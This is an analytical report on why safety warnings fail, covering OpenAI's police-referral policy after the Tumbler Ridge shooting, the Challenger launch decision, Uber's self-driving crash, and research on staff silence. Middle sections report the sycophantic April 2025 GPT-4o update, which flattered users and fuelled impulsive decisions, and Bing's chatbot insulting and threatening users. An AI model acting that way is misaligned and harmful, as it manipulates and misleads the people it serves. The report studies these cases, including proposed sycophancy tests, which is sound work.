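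Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. It also didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. The referrals presumably include both real threats and false alarms, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the proportion without knowing the outcomes. Outsiders also can't estimate how many real threats OpenAI failed to refer, because it didn't release the cases that reviewers considered and rejected.

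OpenAI wrote that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to the report that Rijo cites, the man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began, and it cannot be one of the 200. The case may still be a good example of a referral that protected a child, but it isn't evidence of how the third-quarter referrals turned out.

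OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful addition would be what the police found when they followed up on referrals, though OpenAI would need many different police forces to share that information.

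### Would a call have changed anything?

There are several reasons to think a referral would have failed. The police already knew the household and had once removed firearms from it, which did not prevent the attack. The June conversations described violence and apparently named a mall, but OpenAI says it found no imminent plan in them, so officers might well have talked to the shooter, found nothing to act on and closed the matter. A visit in June would also have come before much of the alleged planning. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington state on a charge of conspiracy to commit murder, alleging that this person gave the shooter advice and money in the six months before the attack. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

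However, OpenAI knew what she was writing in private, and the police probably did not. They had already removed guns from the home, so they would have had reason to take such writing more seriously than a force hearing her name for the first time, and they could have checked whether there were guns in the house again. The police were also the only body likely to put the separate warning signs together. The Decoder reports that she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a mall on the gaming platform Roblox. With a report from OpenAI on file, an officer who later came across that simulation, or went to the house on another call, might have seen a pattern.

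A referral could also have led to the second account. OpenAI found that account after learning the shooter's name from the news, so the same search might have worked months earlier if an investigator had asked for it. OpenAI's rules for government requests allow it to release user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). By the autumn, the second account contained conversations about firearms that would have been much harder to dismiss than the June material.

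All this depends on police staying interested for months in a teenager who had not committed a known offence. A single referral in June would probably not have prevented the shooting, but it had a real chance of doing so, perhaps one in ten or one in five. With eight lives at stake, that chance justified a phone call. The families' Canadian lawyer has called the attack "specific, predictable, and preventable". The public evidence supports "preventable" only in the sense that a referral might have worked. It doesn't yet support "predictable", since many users who write about violence never commit any.

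### The argument over privacy

There were good reasons for the legal team's position at the 2025 meeting. Needless police visits cause distress, and referrals may lead users to hide their thoughts. Referrals also bypass the legal process that police normally need to obtain a user's data from OpenAI, except in emergencies. When OpenAI refers a user on its own initiative, no judge looks at the case first. The imminence requirement kept referrals close to the emergency exception. If OpenAI drops it altogether, the company will be volunteering information in non-emergencies that the police would otherwise have had to justify obtaining. This seems to be the best reason for keeping some version of the requirement, especially in countries whose police or courts offer suspects little protection.

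In the Brazilian case, the authorities held a farmer for nearly eight weeks after a referral. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, the authorities held him on the basis of his side of the conversation alone. A chatbot's reply can change the meaning of what a user writes next, especially if the chatbot suggested the scenario.

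Those who want more referrals can answer that by this point software has already scanned the conversation, several employees may have discussed it, and OpenAI has judged it serious enough for a ban. The user has already lost privacy from OpenAI, so a referral adds only the disclosure to the state. That risk is small for most users, since at the rate of late 2026 OpenAI refers roughly one user in a million each year, though many more may hold back for fear of being referred.

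The plaintiffs go further and argue that OpenAI was protecting itself, not its users. The mother quoted by CityNews asked whether the company was afraid of "losing the illusion of anonymity with your users". OpenAI has a commercial interest in being seen as private. But its users also have an interest in privacy, and the argument for privacy can be sound even if OpenAI makes it out of self-interest. The plaintiffs' claims about motive could matter a great deal in court, but they don't settle how many cases OpenAI should refer to the police.

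Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in fifty of the users who alarm OpenAI's staff as much as this one did would go on to kill eight people, and that calling the police would stop one in ten of those attacks. Preventing one attack would then take 500 referrals, or about 62 for each life saved. Most people would probably accept 62 uncomfortable visits to save a life. If only one in five hundred would attack, saving a life would take about 620 visits, and how officers behave on them would start to matter a good deal. Even 62 referrals would be much harder to accept if each led to eight weeks in custody instead of a conversation at the front door.

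On balance, the case for referral is strong when several trained reviewers are worried and the user has named a target or shown a weapon, as in Texas and apparently in Tumbler Ridge. It is weaker for the much larger number of people who write about violence but give no such concrete sign. Many of the privacy objections are about how a company makes referrals, and it could address some of them by sending the whole conversation and asking for a welfare check instead of treating the user as a suspect.

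OpenAI has also added responses that don't involve the police. It launched parental controls in the autumn of 2025, after it had banned the shooter's first account. In July 2026 it began alerting parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny. The post of 30 October said that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, so a parental alert might have been appropriate in June 2025, had the feature existed. But alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's, and her mother may already have known about her troubles.

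### The apology and the lawsuits

In April 2026 Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Days later, on 29 April, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). One of the families had already sued in British Columbia and dropped that case to join the others. Their lawyers chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and, in most cases, relatives of a wrongfully killed child can recover nothing under British Columbia's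 statute. OpenAI responded that it has a zero-tolerance policy on the use of its tools for violence and had already strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats.

Students and staff who had witnessed the attack filed another 30 suits in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province announced its own suit against OpenAI on 21 September (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026).

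British Columbia's government then lost an election. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that in November Niki Sharma, the outgoing attorney general who had launched the suit, asked the incoming Conservative premier to confirm that the province would continue it. The province was still a plaintiff in early December.

In the most recent ruling, on 3 December 2026, a US federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs, with narrow redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had wanted the logs sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's continuing investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither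 the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing, and that the judge found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent or what it could lawfully have told the police in June 2025, although OpenAI was already making referrals at the time and evidently thought some disclosure was allowed. The court is due to unseal the logs on 8 December. They should allow a direct comparison between what the reviewers could read in June and the threshold they applied. Until now, that comparison has relied on second-hand descriptions.

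### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and would be among the first Canadian laws to impose safety duties directly on AI chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*. Operators would have to protect children, act responsibly and be transparent. The duty to act responsibly includes reducing the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content and having crisis intervention protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. A company that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. For an offence, the maximum would be C$20 million or 5%.

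The main duties that Mondaq lists do not include telling the police about a dangerous user. The crisis protocols could eventually require this, but Mondaq's *Canada Moves To Regulate Online Safety* notes that most of the operational requirements will depend on later regulations. The bill also appears not to require operators to search their services for harmful content. OpenAI's monitoring in June 2025 was voluntary, and under such a law a company that monitored less would face fewer awkward decisions about whether to call the police.

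The bill therefore probably would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI had a procedure for violent users in 2025 and seems to have followed it. It would have complied with a law that only required a procedure, unless the regulator had objected to the threshold. The requirement to publish a digital safety plan might help if the regulations make companies explain when they call the police.

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, views the bill more favourably. In CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), he argues that it would make cases against AI companies easier to bring by giving the companies explicit legal responsibilities. He thinks existing criminal offences would be adequate alongside it. Sharma disagreed and asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code, which the bill would not do, to create "a clear line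 to accountability".

The bill was still before Parliament in late September 2026. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reported in June that, according to officials, the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. On that timeline, there would be no working regulator until about the end of 2028. The bill's duties would also not cover private messages on social media and similar services. US prosecutors say the shooter exchanged private messages on Discord every day with the person now accused of helping her.

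## Launch decisions that overrode internal doubts

Warnings about a product often come just before a launch, when managers already have a date, good test results and someone waiting for delivery. The person with the doubt may have only a judgement that something is wrong. Before the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers argued against launching in a meeting that lasted about two and a half hours, but managers overruled them.

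### Cold weather and O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the hot gas in, the second as a backup for the first.

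Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had worried about the joints for at least a year. On a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F (12°C), gas got past the first ring in two joints and left black soot. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, suspected the cold, because a cold ring is harder and so slower to fill the gap that opens when the rocket ignites. He compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A delay of a fraction of a second was dangerous because the backup ring soon became unreliable too. Thiokol estimated that the backup ring would seal within the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to do so between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance after that.

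The forecast for the launch on 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C).

### The teleconference

At 8:45 the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began a conference call with NASA managers at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Testimony published by the Presidential Commission shows how Thiokol came to withdraw that recommendation.

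Boisjoly said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked, but he knew the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that a 53°F minimum might ground the shuttle until April.

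Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

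Some data supported the managers. In tests, a ring with 125 thousandths of an inch cut out of it had still sealed, while the worst erosion in flight in this type of joint was 53 thousandths. But those tests measured how much damage a ring could take, and Boisjoly was worried about how slowly a cold ring would move. Mulloy also cited two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed in time. These were much more relevant, although they used a test device rather than a real booster joint.

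The engineers lost the argument on the call, and nobody told the officials who made the final launch decision that the engineers had objected. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to discuss the ships waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that the matter belonged at his own level and had been resolved there. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have refused to launch had he known, though he said so with hindsight.

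### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail.

Nobody could have proved that the joints would fail in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearing that five of Challenger's joints had held, so such a proof would have been wrong about most of them. The engineers had evidence of a higher risk, which is a good reason to delay if the burden of proof is on those who want to launch, but counts for nothing if the doubters have to show that disaster is certain.

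Some people on the call dispute that the burden of proof shifted. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), in a paper that Boisjoly co-wrote, quote another Thiokol engineer who thought the call was very much like a normal readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk for a few hours of schedule. They reply that the boosters were certified only down to 40°F, so it is hard to see how NASA could have considered them ready unless it assumed they would work until someone showed otherwise. Boisjoly had a stake in this argument, and Lund had an obvious reason to share the blame with Marshall. Still, the doubters had to produce numbers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA's own safety assessments of the shuttle as a whole were all qualitative.

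Better numbers could have been put together. The Presidential Commission found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. The managers had looked only at the seven flights with damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

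C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the dividing line between warm and cold comes from looking at the results first.

Edward Tufte, who writes about data display, has argued that a single chart of temperature against damage would have stopped the Challenger launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all the flights but did not have them, and that Tufte's chart mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. Boisjoly also said on the call that he had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. If that is right, Thiokol's engineers lost the argument partly because they lacked measurements they had already asked for.

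### Vaughan's "normalization of deviance"

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger disaster, explained in an interview with Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the actions she had first thought were violations were consistent with NASA's own rules. She had started from the familiar view that managers under pressure to launch ignored their engineers. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", but that she then found something completely different in the archives.

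Vaughan's alternative is the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to accept what outsiders would see as a danger sign. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When they did, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided there was enough safety margin and flew again, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan's *System Effects* gives three reasons the damage didn't look alarming at the time. A bad flight was often followed by a good one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some of the worst results came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. And damage eventually became so common that it seemed normal. Senior officials could not easily correct the mistake, because their information came from the same project teams that had made it.

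Much of the record supports this. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the seals were critical but that it was safe to keep flying. Boisjoly's main chart on the eve of the launch included his reasons for having been comfortable with flights in normal conditions. In July 1985 NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. In December a Thiokol engineer asked for the unsolved O-ring problem to be marked as closed in the tracking system. He testified that he did it "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff entered the closure, apparently by mistake, so the problem did not come up as an open constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

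Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the decision on the night of 27 January. The Thiokol engineers did not regard the cold that night as normal, and one of them, Robert Ebeling, had already told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer, which is compatible with Vaughan's theory. Years of accepted seal erosion help explain why Marshall found the engineers' case weak, and the commercial relationship helps explain why Thiokol gave way in half an hour.

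The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem was bad managers, replacing them should help. NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible and changed many of its procedures, yet it lost Columbia 17 years later after a similar history of tolerating foam damage. Managers again expected worried engineers to prove there was a danger. The board that investigated Columbia largely adopted Vaughan's explanation, but its agreement is not independent support because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents.

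### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice with much less at stake. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, is unusually frank about how this happened.

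The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said in its early assessment that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the company ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that don't involve users, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings and how they used it. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off.

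OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' "subjective flags", as it called them, were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched, mainly because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Some testers had raised vague concerns about the change in tone and style, but nobody had listed sycophancy as something to look for in the hands-on testing, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. No launch evaluation measured it either. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so there was no threshold at which doubts about the model's personality would block one.

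The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the internal doubts were more specific than this. According to the newspaper, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users, and the version had done better in the A/B test partly because people were more likely to come back to the app. If the report is right, the decision makers had information that came close to identifying the fault, and the increase in return visits counted in the update's favour even though the fault may have caused it.

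The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a quick recovery. Unlike a shuttle launch, a model release can be reversed, which also makes it easier to approve. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the model had a great many conversations in those few days, some of them with people asking for advice about their health or relationships.

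OpenAI afterwards changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, a rule that would have applied directly to the April decision. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. However, it did not say how strong a doubt must be to block a launch, or give testers the power to delay one themselves. A manager could still weigh the testers' concern against good test results and release the update.

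### Complaints from the Bing trials

Trial users warned Microsoft about a Bing chatbot before the public launch. In November 2022, one user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was rude and hostile. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that this was useless because nobody would listen. Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot to the public on 7 February 2023. Within days, users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and he should leave his wife.

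Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the columnist that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. The forum complaint suggests that a trial had already revealed something very similar. It is not publicly known whether the trial used the same underlying model, or whether anyone who approved the launch had read the complaint, so the warning may never have reached them. A separate warning apparently did reach Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had advised Microsoft to move more slowly because reducing the inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time.

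About a week after the launch, Microsoft said the chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, and the company soon limited conversations to five exchanges. Tests built around ordinary searches would have missed the problem, since few people ask a search engine 15 questions in a row.

### When a measurement should overrule a hunch

Testers' hunches should not always override test results. Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many products that turn out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and has not said how often its testers had misgivings about the others. If somebody suspects a new model is worse at arithmetic but a broad arithmetic test shows it is better, the company should believe the test.

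A measurement should overrule a doubt only if it would probably have come out differently had the doubt been right. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 12%. Now suppose the update passes an A/B test that 90% of sound updates pass. The effect of that result depends entirely on how faulty updates do in the same test:

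| Share of faulty updates that pass the A/B test | Probability of a fault after unease and a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 12% |

The cost rule for alarms also applies here, where *C* is the cost of a needless delay and *L* is the harm that a justified delay would avert. If *L* is 20 times *C*, the company should wait whenever the probability of a fault is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). It should therefore launch in the first row of the table and wait in the other two, even though the testers' unease and the test result are the same in all three. The last row is probably the closest to GPT-4o's case, because people tend to like being agreed with, so a flattering model could do as well as a sound one in an A/B test, or better.

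Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights has the same weakness. Even if each flight had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed about 29% of the time, so the record could not rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. The earlier flights also provided little evidence about extreme cold. The air was at 36°F when Challenger took off, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch, according to extracts from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

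Decision makers can also misjudge *C*. On 27 January, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, but Mulloy was considering the effect of a permanent 53°F rule, which might have stopped launches for months. NASA could have postponed one launch and argued about the rule later. OpenAI expected its update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little by getting it a week or two later.

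### What the tests needed to measure

For the O-rings, the crucial measurement was how quickly a cold ring seals in a joint that is opening under pressure. A table of all previous flights by temperature would have been a workable substitute, and someone at NASA could presumably have made one in a day. For Bing, testers needed to hold long conversations with the chatbot, sometimes arguing with it or threatening to report it.

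Sycophancy is harder to measure because it has to be separated from ordinary politeness. One test is to show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and see how much more it praises the user's. Another is to have the user object to a correct answer and count how often the model gives in. Running both tests on the old and new versions would have put a number on "slightly off" that could be compared with the A/B results. The A/B test could also have included a question some days later about whether the advice was good, since users who like being told to quit a job may feel differently once they have quit.

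Tests like these depend on a tester saying what the fault might be and on someone having time to check before launch. OpenAI was better placed than most companies to do this because it already had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot. But in April 2025 their work was not yet part of the launch process.

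## Why staff stay silent and managers do not listen

The night before the Challenger launch, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and the engineers who had argued against launching said nothing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this kind of silence since the 1960s. They have found several causes, some with much better evidence than others.

### Diffusion of responsibility

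People may fail to report a danger because they assume somebody else will. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this on students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the personal problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, asked for help and made choking sounds. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell someone.

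| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Five witnesses might still seem safer for the victim than one. If each of five people reports with probability 0.31, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

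1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84,

which is about the same as for a single witness. If all five had behaved as if they were alone, the chance would have been above 99.9%. Help also comes later in the larger group. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone witness would have gone for help about half the time and a group of five not at all.

The students who stayed in their rooms still cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Telling such people to care more would probably achieve little.

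The groups were small, but the main result is well replicated. A 2011 meta-analysis of more than 7,700 participants by Fischer and colleagues found that people are less likely to help when others are present, although the effect is weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies. It may also be weaker when bystanders can see each other. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten.

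Staff at an AI company can usually talk to each other, so the intercom experiment fits some of their situations better than others. It fits a shared queue of flagged conversations quite well, since a reviewer may not know whether a colleague has already passed a case on. It explains the Tumbler Ridge decision poorly, because the OpenAI employees discussed the case together and some of them urged managers to call the police.

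### Reluctance to deliver bad news

Even people who know that reporting is their job may put it off or soften the message. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the mum effect in 1970. In their experiments, students learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news, and then had the chance to tell that person. They passed on the good news more often and more fully, even though they were not to blame for the bad news.

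Other laboratory studies have repeatedly found the same reluctance. Part of it seems to come from messengers' worry about how they will look. In a 1987 experiment by Bond and Anderson, people took longer to give someone a failing test result than a passing one, but only when the recipient could see them. That suggests a written or anonymous channel could help. Laboratory studies are weaker evidence of how much the effect matters in a company, where a concern may go through three or four people before it reaches an executive and each can soften it a little.

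In their 2000 work on organisational silence, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken tried to explain why whole workforces keep quiet. They argued that managers who dislike criticism, and who believe that employees are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy, tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to raise concerns with them. Employees then conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous and pass this belief on to new colleagues.

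This is a theory, not an experimental finding. In a later study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), 85% of 40 employees said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation. The study shows that silence is common at work, but its sample is too small to show how often the concerns people withhold are serious.

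### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, asked what makes people willing to speak up. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety more often asked for help and discussed errors, and teams that did this tended to perform better.

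In an earlier study of hospital wards, Edmondson found that the better-run units recorded more medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report errors, and probably did not make more of them. Similarly, an AI developer whose staff raise few safety concerns may have good products or frightened employees, and one cannot tell which from the number of concerns alone.

The link between psychological safety and speaking up is also well replicated. A 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, covering 136 samples and more than 22,000 people, found that psychological safety is associated with more information sharing and learning. Most of the studies are surveys, so cause and effect are less certain. For example, a team may feel safe because its work is going well.

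When people speak up more, their organisations have more false alarms to sort through. Edmondson's research is about whether people speak up, and it doesn't show that organisations handle the extra reports well.

### The deaf effect

Managers sometimes hear a clear report of trouble and continue anyway, which researchers who study failing software projects call the deaf effect. In a typical experiment, the participant plays a manager whose project is close to completion. An auditor or colleague reports a serious fault, and the participant decides whether to continue. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) found that participants were more likely to ignore the report if the messenger lacked credibility. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) found that managers listened more to an auditor they saw as a partner than to one they saw as an opponent.

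The deaf effect has the weakest evidence of the findings covered here. It has been studied far less than the bystander effect, many of the studies share an author, and participants have nothing at stake when they decide the fate of an imaginary project. It can also be reasonable to discount a source that has often been wrong. But managers may judge credibility by rank, friendliness or loyalty, which are poor guides to whether a technical claim is right.

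Staff silence and managers' failure to listen probably make each other worse. An employee who speaks up takes a personal risk in exchange for some chance of changing the decision. If managers rarely act on reports, that chance is small and keeping quiet becomes the sensible choice. Managers then hear mostly from people with little to lose, such as those about to leave, and can easily write them off as disgruntled.

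### The Uber email

Robbie Miller warned Uber about its self-driving cars when he was about to leave the company. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, sent an 890-word email on 13 March 2018. He sent it to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit; Jon Thomason, the unit's vice president of software; and five other executives and lawyers.

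Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the technology or poor behaviour by the operators, who sat behind the wheel as a backup. He said a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. Several operators seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained, and operators were rarely fired even for repeated driving infractions. BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* adds two incidents from the email. One car drove along a pavement for several metres, and another avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. Miller complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks. He would have expected the pavement incident to ground the whole fleet at Waymo, Google's self-driving company, where he had worked before.

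He also recommended that Uber cut its fleet by up to 85%, stop tests after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately. The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* notes that he wanted junior staff to be able to halt testing. Fortune (2018) quotes his call for "a culture rooted in safety".

According to Gizmodo, the executives did not reply, but Miller's superior told him the team would look into the matter. Five days after the email, on the night of 18 March, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

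The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up only about a second before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

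Much of what the investigators found about the unit fits Miller's complaints:

- It employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations had that job as an extra duty, without experience in safety management.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's.
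- About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

The two accounts differ on some points. Uber's records show 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month, far below Miller's figure for February. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller seems to have counted damage that operators caused while driving manually, which would explain some of the gap. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year and fired nine of them, so it did punish some infractions severely. Still, The Information reported that 20 current and former employees had corroborated the email's claims.

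Five days is a short time to reorganise a testing programme, so it would be unfair to blame the recipients for not doing so by 18 March. But they could have paused testing in a day, as Uber did on 19 March. If Uber had cut the fleet by 85% straight away, this car would probably not have been on the road. They could also have started watching the operators' recordings, which would have been much easier. That might have revealed the problem if this operator had behaved similarly on earlier trips, as she had already driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

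A case counts as an escalation failure or not depending on whether anyone made a considered decision. A promise that "the team" would review the email, apparently with no named person and no date, is weak evidence of such a decision. The email also went to seven people, so each could assume that another would deal with it, although nobody has shown that this is why they did not reply. The clearer failure came earlier, when managers left reports of individual incidents unread for weeks.

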